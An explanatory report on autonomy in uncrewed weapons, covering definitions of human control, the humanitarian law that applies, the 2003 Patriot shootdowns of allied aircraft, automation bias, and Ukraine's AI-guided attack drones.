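# Autonomy in uncrewed military systems: human control, legal responsibility, safety testing and working with allies

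## Autonomy in uncrewed weapons and the law that applies

An uncrewed system, commonly called a drone, is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, in the air, on land, on the sea or under it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can have either property without the other, because "uncrewed" describes where the people are and "autonomous" describes which tasks they have handed over. People often confuse the two because many of the weapons in the news are both.

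Most drones in current wars have little autonomy. The small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers each one into its target by live video. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that each such strike takes three to six people. They include the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

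A weapon on a crewed warship can still be autonomous. In automatic mode, a close-in gun detects an incoming missile and fires without waiting for a sailor to approve the shot. Such a gun is an autonomous weapon under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Autonomy in this sense does not require artificial intelligence, so a mine also qualifies, although it needs only a sensor and a trigger. A drone that finds its own way to a point on the map is not an autonomous weapon for that reason alone.

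### The steps of an attack

A loitering munition is a drone that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. If the target is a tank, people or machines have to search the ground, detect an object, identify it as an enemy tank, decide to attack it, carry out the strike and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

Software can take over much of this work. It can fly the search pattern, without satellite navigation if necessary. It can pick out vehicle-like shapes in the video and compare them with a target profile, which is a stored description of, for example, a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed and a direction of travel. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as already routine in Ukraine. Software can also steer the drone through the last stretch to the target, which is known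 as terminal guidance. The decision to attack is a different sort of step, in which the software applies a rule that people set beforehand, such as attacking when the match with the profile is close enough. Another drone or people on the ground usually assess the result, since the munition is destroyed in the attack.

The same airframe could fly two different missions. In one, an operator sees a tank in the video and marks it, and the drone goes after that tank. In the other, the operator draws a box on a map, loads a profile for tanks and launches the drone, which attacks whatever matches the profile.

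| Step | Operator marks one tank | Drone searches for any tank |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Operator, by video | Software, inside the area the operator set |
| Detect | Operator, perhaps with prompts from software | Software |
| Identify | Operator | Software, by matching the profile |
| Decide | Operator, about this tank | Commander, at launch, about anything that might match |
| Strike | Operator or terminal guidance | Software |
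| Assess | People, through another sensor | People, through another sensor |

The missions differ at the identification and decision stages. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise treat the identification, selection and engagement of targets as the critical functions. A drone's other functions can be highly automated while a person still chooses the target.

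### Levels of autonomy

The US military classifies weapons by what their operators do rather than by how sophisticated the machinery is. Its definitions are in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone flying at a tank the operator has marked is semi-autonomous, even if the operator loses contact and software steers it the rest of the way. A drone looking for any tank is autonomous, because it selects its target as well as engaging it. The Department of Defense says a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of target or a particular model of tank does not.

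An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its operator can watch it and stop an engagement in time. Suppose the searching drone sends back a picture of the tank it has found. The drone is operator-supervised if it then attacks unless the operator cancels, but semi-autonomous if it waits for approval, because the operator is then selecting the target. The two could look almost identical on a screen, each with one button, but if the operator is distracted or the radio fails, the operator-supervised drone attacks and the semi-autonomous one does not.

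A more popular set of terms describes the human's place in relation to a "loop" of decisions. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons to a human "on the loop" and fully autonomous weapons to a human "out of the loop". The match is usable but informal, and Persi Paoli and colleagues note that no formal scale of levels of control exists.

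The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in the field. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends partly on how well people aim and time the shot. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security analysis, describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets, and the directive does not settle the question.

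The level of autonomy depends as much on how a force uses a weapon as on the weapon itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. An outside observer could not tell from inspecting the drone which setting its owner would choose in a war.

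Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon from the early 1990s, could find and destroy enemy radars without an operator choosing them. It is harder to establish how autonomous newer drones are. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U can perceive, select and engage targets with no operator control. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but states in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and it seems safest to treat reports about any one system as claims about what it can do, which may differ from what it did in a given strike.

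The software that chooses the target may not be on the drone. A decision support system proposes or ranks targets for people but does not fire. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such tools. CSIS argues that the US definition should cover software that commands weapons, because targets are increasingly chosen there. In the tank example, if a program on a distant server picks the tank and an operator approves it after a two-second glance, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous, although the operator has contributed very little.

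### The rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight. It does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but states agree that it covers them. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that states disagree over how it applies and whether the existing rules are enough. The main rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. The ICRC offers the most detailed interpretation of these rules for autonomous weapons, but it is also campaigning for a new treaty, and some of its conclusions go further than certain states would accept.

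The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Someone therefore has to judge what the object is and what it is doing at that time. The operator and the commander who ordered the attack make that judgment about one vehicle in the case of the marked tank, while the commander of the search mission has to make it before launch about every object in the area that could match the target profile.

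Tanks are a comparatively easy case. The ICRC classes them, along with warships and military radars, as military objectives "by nature", whose status rarely changes. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and a profile for such trucks would also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger the weapon, the ICRC regards launching it as an indiscriminate attack. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection within seconds. This problem extends to tanks, because a crew climbing out with their hands up is protected, but a profile based on hull shape and heat signature includes no information about the crew.

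Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for comparing the two, so whoever plans, decides on or launches the attack has to judge in advance, with the information available. An operator who has marked a tank beside an apartment block can see the block and may be able to wait for the tank to move, but a commander who sends a drone to search for a tank does not know whether it will find one in a field or outside a clinic. The military advantage varies too, since a tank at the head of an assault matters more than an identical one far from the fighting.

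Commanders can sometimes count the military advantage of several strikes together. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes form one concerted attack, for example when loitering weapons strike radars as part of an assault on an air-defense system. Otherwise, it holds that each strike must be justified by its own advantage, which could apply to a drone swarm that attacks tanks one at a time over an afternoon.

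Precautions in attack are the steps people must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time. The treaty addresses several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they apply to commanders and planners as well as the person at the controls.

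Autonomy causes the most trouble for the duty to cancel an attack. If the radio link drops after an operator has marked the tank, nobody can call the drone back. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands soon after the gunner's last look, whereas a searching drone might stay up for an hour while a column of refugees enters the area. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed or lack of an off switch does not excuse a commander who fails to cancel an attack. If another available weapon would have let a person intervene and reduce the harm, the rule may require the commander to use that one.

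A commander's legal duties at launch depend on when an "attack" begins. The ICRC places it at activation, since no person makes any assessment after that, but concedes that views diverge. One could also say that it begins when the drone's sensor finds a match. On the ICRC's reading, a commander must be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Nobody can make that judgment for an unrestricted weapon. It becomes manageable with tight limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, preferably in a place with no civilians. A ten-minute search of open steppe where only enemy armor is moving might meet this standard, but a night-long search over a town almost certainly would not.

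The weapon review comes much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that is developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, the state's legal reviewers make this judgment, and they consider the weapon's normal or expected use rather than a particular attack. They depend on engineers and test results, because they cannot assess a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict. The ICRC holds that a change affecting how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a fresh review. New recognition software for the tank drone could well be such a change. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire or modify these weapons. After a favorable review, the commander must still judge whether each use is lawful,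 because a drone that is lawful over the steppe can be unlawful over the town.

### Human control and human judgment

None of these rules states how closely a person must be involved in each strike. Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand a weapon's use of force, limit it and be able to stop it. US policy instead uses the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

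In the tank search, a commander who knows the area, has confirmed that only enemy armor is there and has set a short time limit has exercised a good deal of judgment. That might satisfy the US standard even with no radio link to the drone. Someone who insists on meaningful human control would probably object that nobody can stop the drone. It is hard to be sure because, as Just Security points out, both phrases are vague. Negotiators discussing a treaty in Geneva have tried wording that combines the two.

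### Why militaries want autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give drones more autonomy. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to a person, which CSIS calls the tether, and tend to crash or drift off course if the enemy jams it or a hill blocks it. One remedy is terminal guidance, in which an operator chooses the target while the link still works and software guides the last stretch, though the operator may lose the chance to call off the strike. The other is to let the drone search for targets beyond radio range, where a person can neither choose the target nor call off the strike. The Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or request further input from the operator. A weapon whose link is jammed cannot get that input, so it has to break off.

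Operators are in short supply because each drone strike takes three to six people, so a hundred simultaneous strikes would occupy 300 to 600. Those people do different jobs, and software that replaces the pilot saves a scarce, highly trained person while it can leave the choice of target to humans. Replacing the commander who approves the attack saves one more person but gives up much more human control. A shortage of pilots is therefore a good argument for automating the steering, but a weaker one for automating target selection.

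The large number of drones in use also puts pressure on that last person. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The United States wants to fight in a similar way. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Defense Department aims to have a new command for such weapons in initial operation by October 1, 2027, whose mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An operator who oversees fifty drones may still be formally in or on the loop but can give each strike little attention. Drones in a swarm also react to one another and can behave in ways that nobody planned, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm.

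The US government also argues, in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce collateral damage. If so, more human intervention would not always mean less harm. The government's claim is empirical, and it has to hold when an enemy is using decoys, false signals and hacking. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to be less reliable in those conditions than in peacetime.

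Speed is the oldest reason for autonomy in weapons, and it is why warships have automatic guns. A missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond, too few for a person to approve each shot (being "in the loop"), so the crew instead supervises the system and can stop an engagement (being "on the loop"). How well they can do so depends on the time they have and the information on their screens. Much of the judgment therefore happens earlier, in deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers, and what the software will treat as a missile.

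## The 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns of allied aircraft

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. On March 23, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. On April 2, another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

Patriot was a crewed system, and the soldiers at its consoles could have held fire. The shootdowns still matter for uncrewed weapons because the soldiers relied on software to identify each object on the radar, and it was wrong both times. Investigators also had far more information than they usually would after a drone strike. The British inquiry examined the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder and took evidence from witnesses in both countries.

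### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and a set of missile launchers, and it normally works under a battalion headquarters. Hawley, an engineering psychologist for the US Army with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that fires unless an operator stops it.

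The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its software was too "brittle" for this, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle each engagement manually. The Army emerged from the war confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced the training and experience level of its crews.

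By 2003 Patriot's task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. In both shootdowns, the system reported a missile.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The chain of failures started with the aircraft's identification signal.

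In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or another aircraft sends a radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is also silent. Coalition aircraft had an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. Ground crew found the Tornado's Mode 4 working before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. However, the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It thought the most likely explanation was a kind of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The coalition had procedures for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they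 knew of the failure.

The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 challenges but did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded, which the board counted as a contributory factor. The codes might not have saved the aircraft, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

Patriot's software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they drew on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, and its flight profile met these criteria. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The software had applied its criteria as written, but the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

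The crew had little to check the symbol against. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters rather than with machine autonomy. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

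The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defense, and they did. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

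The board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot and how the Army used it: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

US Central Command, which ran the war, placed more emphasis on the failed transponder. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to that failure, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was disciplined. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but the American one could leave the impression that a working transponder was all the coalition needed. That is hard to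 accept, because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Some friendly aircraft were therefore going to fail to reply, and the Patriot counted a missing reply as a sign of hostility.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

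On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks", according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer type of missile that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

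The Tornado's crew died because soldiers decided to fire based on bad information. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire on the F/A-18. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The precaution that commanders had added after the first shootdown let people veto a launch, but it also made getting ready and firing a single act, which the director thought were separate.

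The investigators mostly looked at the people involved. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The findings took more than 20 months to come out. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

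### What the people in the loop could know

A human was formally in the loop when the Tornado was lost. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves at one particular track after an IFF check. Under the definitions in the US directive, that looks like a semi-autonomous engagement because an operator selected the target.

The crew, however, selected a symbol and could not see the aircraft itself. They also could not properly reach the network that carried the information most likely to contradict the software. Even the IFF check was less useful than it seemed, because the software had already counted the missing reply as a reason to call the track a missile. A crew that used IFF as an independent check was therefore seeing the same evidence twice.

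The crew could still have waited. The board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, so their decision mattered. But waiting would have meant going against their training and risking their lives on the screen being wrong, with a minute to think. An earlier Patriot failure had shown how deadly a missed missile could be. In 1991 a timing error in the system's software let an Iraqi Scud through to a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 soldiers.

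Experts disagree about whether more human control would have helped much. The Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more in running a battery, and changing the software, displays and training to allow this. *Machine Failing* doubts that this would have been enough, because even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system's classifications. It puts more blame on a development process in which soldiers first tried the system only after it was too late to change the basic design. The Tornado case suggests that both are partly right. A bigger role for the crew would have achieved little with the same display and the same minute to decide, but a working link to headquarters might have given them a reason to hold fire.

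Hawley accepts that defending against a large missile attack still takes a high level of automation. He also reports that US policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and that in practice, having a person at the console has often been enough to meet the requirement.

People also misidentify friendly aircraft when they clearly make the final decision themselves. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Task & Purpose reported that the Navy's investigation found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone asked the ship over the radio to stop shooting. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the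 first report of the engagement.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output when there is reason to question it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it.

Hawley considers unwarranted trust in automation a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns and explains how it develops. Operators become complacent when a system works well for a long time, and they skip checks they would otherwise make. Their job changes from controlling the weapon to watching it, which people do badly over long periods, and they lose the practice they would need to take over. The general responsible for Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

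The Tornado shootdown is an imperfect example of the bias, because the Patriot crew had hardly any evidence against the software and deferring to it may have been reasonable. The Army was more obviously overconfident. It had taught its crews to trust the system despite warnings from its own tests and from Hawley, who had written a paper on the danger in 1992. Hawley's evidence also comes from long observation, which makes it difficult to separate bias from missing information or simple obedience to training.

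An experiment can separate them, because researchers decide what people know and what advice they get. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one with about 9,000 adults in nine countries and published it in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and the researchers varied the advice, including whether it came from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the decision aid also mattered.

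This pattern fits Hawley's worry that short training courses may teach soldiers enough to rely on a system but not enough to doubt it. The survey supports little beyond this, because its participants were members of the public, apparently under no threat of attack, and general knowledge of AI is not the same as knowing how a particular weapon fails.

### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

Patriot did its main job, defending against ballistic missiles, well in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, so nearly a fifth of its eleven engagements killed friendly aircrew.

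A small error rate can produce shootdowns like these when almost everything in the sky is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would classify 99.975 percent of friendly flights correctly but still raise about ten false alarms. A track labeled as a missile on the crew's screen would then be slightly more likely to be a friendly aircraft than an enemy missile. The fault would have about a 93 percent chance of never appearing in a trial with 300 friendly flights.

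Better testing of Patriot would not have helped much unless someone had acted on the results. *Machine Failing* cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had identified the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. The Defense Science Board was also puzzled that the known weakness of Mode 4 had never led to a robust fix.

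Pilots knew about the problem too, and many feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. On March 25, two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a misidentified US F-16, and the pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Divided command made such mistakes harder to prevent. According to the Ministry of Defence, an air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense, while a land headquarters in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defenses. The two had liaison officers, but the return procedures that the Tornado followed did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships also lacked the links to share and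 match their tracks. Common data standards between allies only partly address this problem.

The British board of inquiry and the senior commander who reviewed its work recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF failed, a cockpit warning for every type of failure, and an IFF check with a control authority after each takeoff. They also wanted closer coordination between the people who planned the airspace and those who ran operations. The United States controlled the classification criteria and firing doctrine, so the board could recommend only that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the investigators did. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4 and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

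Immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was fortunate that Iraq launched no more of these missiles. The Army later added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but did not substantially lengthen their training. As of 2017, tests of new Patriot software were still producing incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the planned scenario.

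## Ukraine's attack drones that steer themselves to the target

The pilot of a small Ukrainian attack drone normally sees the target on live video, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 fired at symbols on a radar screen. The video depends on a radio link. So that drones can strike without one, Ukraine and then Russia have put software in control of the last part of many attacks.

### Why jamming led to terminal guidance

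Russian forces jam drones in two ways, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. Portable jammers drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 meters of a valuable vehicle or position, while larger stations disrupt them over much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces has acknowledged that Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones.

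A portable jammer is usually at or near the target, so the pilot tends to lose the picture just before impact. Even a working link can delay the video by two to three seconds, and a truck at 50 kilometers an hour travels roughly 30 to 40 meters in that time.

Terminal guidance helps with both problems, because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range and let the software steer the drone the rest of the way. Janes reported from a NATO-Ukraine forum in June 2024 that Ukraine was already deploying drones that could attack pre-selected targets in this way. Five months later, The Christian Science Monitor carried a Reuters report that Ukraine had dozens of such systems, though only a small proportion of its drones used them.

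According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use of A.I. guidance on short-range drones began in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 240 kilometers behind the front, followed in 2026. Axe mentions Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025 and left somewhat disillusioned, partly because the drones were so easy to jam. Axe thinks this guidance has since largely solved that problem.

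### The pilot's part and the software's part

VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems, according to drone makers who spoke to CSIS. The pilot flies the drone to the target area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. The software then flies the drone to the target, following it if it moves. The pilot can make small corrections while the link is up, but the drone continues alone if the link is lost. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100 and works similarly. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target on the screen and the software takes over the flying.

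Under the US definitions these are semi-autonomous weapons, because the pilot decides what to attack. The quality of that decision depends on the video the pilot sees. Many drones still use analog video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* (2025) includes comments made to Reuters by a pilot with the call sign Mex, who needed guidance to hit "what appeared to be a Russian tank" about 20 kilometers away.

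CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the software, but they can do so only while the link works. The stretch without a link is usually short. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a report by the British outlet Forces News that software steers the last several hundred meters. At an assumed 100 kilometers an hour, a drone covers 500 meters in 18 seconds and crosses a jammer's 300-meter zone in 11 seconds. The Ukrainian company ZIR System says its guidance kit can steer a drone for up to 3 kilometers, which would take almost two minutes at that speed.

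A tank's crew could climb out and surrender within 18 seconds, although the tank would still be a military vehicle. A soldier on foot whom the drone is chasing could also surrender in that time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026) lists infantry among the targets in the images that Ukrainian companies use to train their software.

### How many drones, and how often they hit

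Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, according to CSIS, or about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it was building a year. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet using AI drones on a large scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

By August 2026 the Ukrainian government counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. It aimed to put such software on every drone at the front, but these figures don't show how many drones had it. The next month, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without a starting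 figure, this doesn't show how many strikes there were.

The closest available count covers only one model, the Hornet, a loitering munition from the US company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites an unnamed defense source who said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 2.4 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), but it is unclear how many of those have guidance. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that the former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov attributed 95 percent of battlefield strikes to drones, but that figure includes drones that people fly all the way to the target.

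The best source on hit rates is still CSIS's interviews with front-line operators, who said that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. CSIS estimates that guidance raises the rate from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. It calls this a three- to fourfold gain, although those ranges allow for a 3.5- to 8-fold gain. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manual drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If that is the fair baseline, guidance roughly doubles the hit rate.

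These numbers come from people who fly, buy or sell the drones, not from a comparison of guided and unguided drones under the same conditions. Pilots can lock on only if the drone has survived the trip and the target is in view, so a guided hit rate that counted only those flights would be too high. Guidance probably helps a lot, but no particular multiple seems reliable. CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This is probably the same evidence in another form, because a 12 percent hit rate implies about eight drones per hit and a 75 percent rate implies 1.3.

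In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, ran something closer to a controlled test. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometers, acquire a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. According to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, passing required two hits in at most three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed. With so few attempts, though, a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits three-quarters of the time would pass about 84 percent of the time. The pass mark also counted hits on the intended vehicle, so little can be inferred from the results about how often the software would have picked a wrong one.

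Published ranges describe either how far away the software can recognize a target or how far the drone can fly. According to CSIS, software in combat recognizes targets from about 1 kilometer away on average, and from up to 2 kilometers in the best conditions, compared with 300 meters in earlier versions. Flight ranges are much longer. In a government trial, new first-person-view drones flew up to 25 kilometers and struck targets under jamming, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* (2026). Rozouvan's source puts the Hornet's range at more than 200 kilometers.

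### Decoys, weather and lost targets

Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns as decoys. Ukraine's defense ministry claims that its mid-range drones can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface and engine heat (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). The Fourth Law made a similar claim about its own system to WhoWhatWhy, an online news outlet. Neither account includes an error rate. CSIS agrees that the software can help against decoys, but reports that it performs worse in combat than in controlled conditions. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns all make recognition harder.

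Russian crews have also painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the software, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Ukrainian engineers respond by frequently retraining the software on new battlefield images. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a change that affects how a weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new weapon review, and it would be hard to complete reviews as often as the software is retrained.

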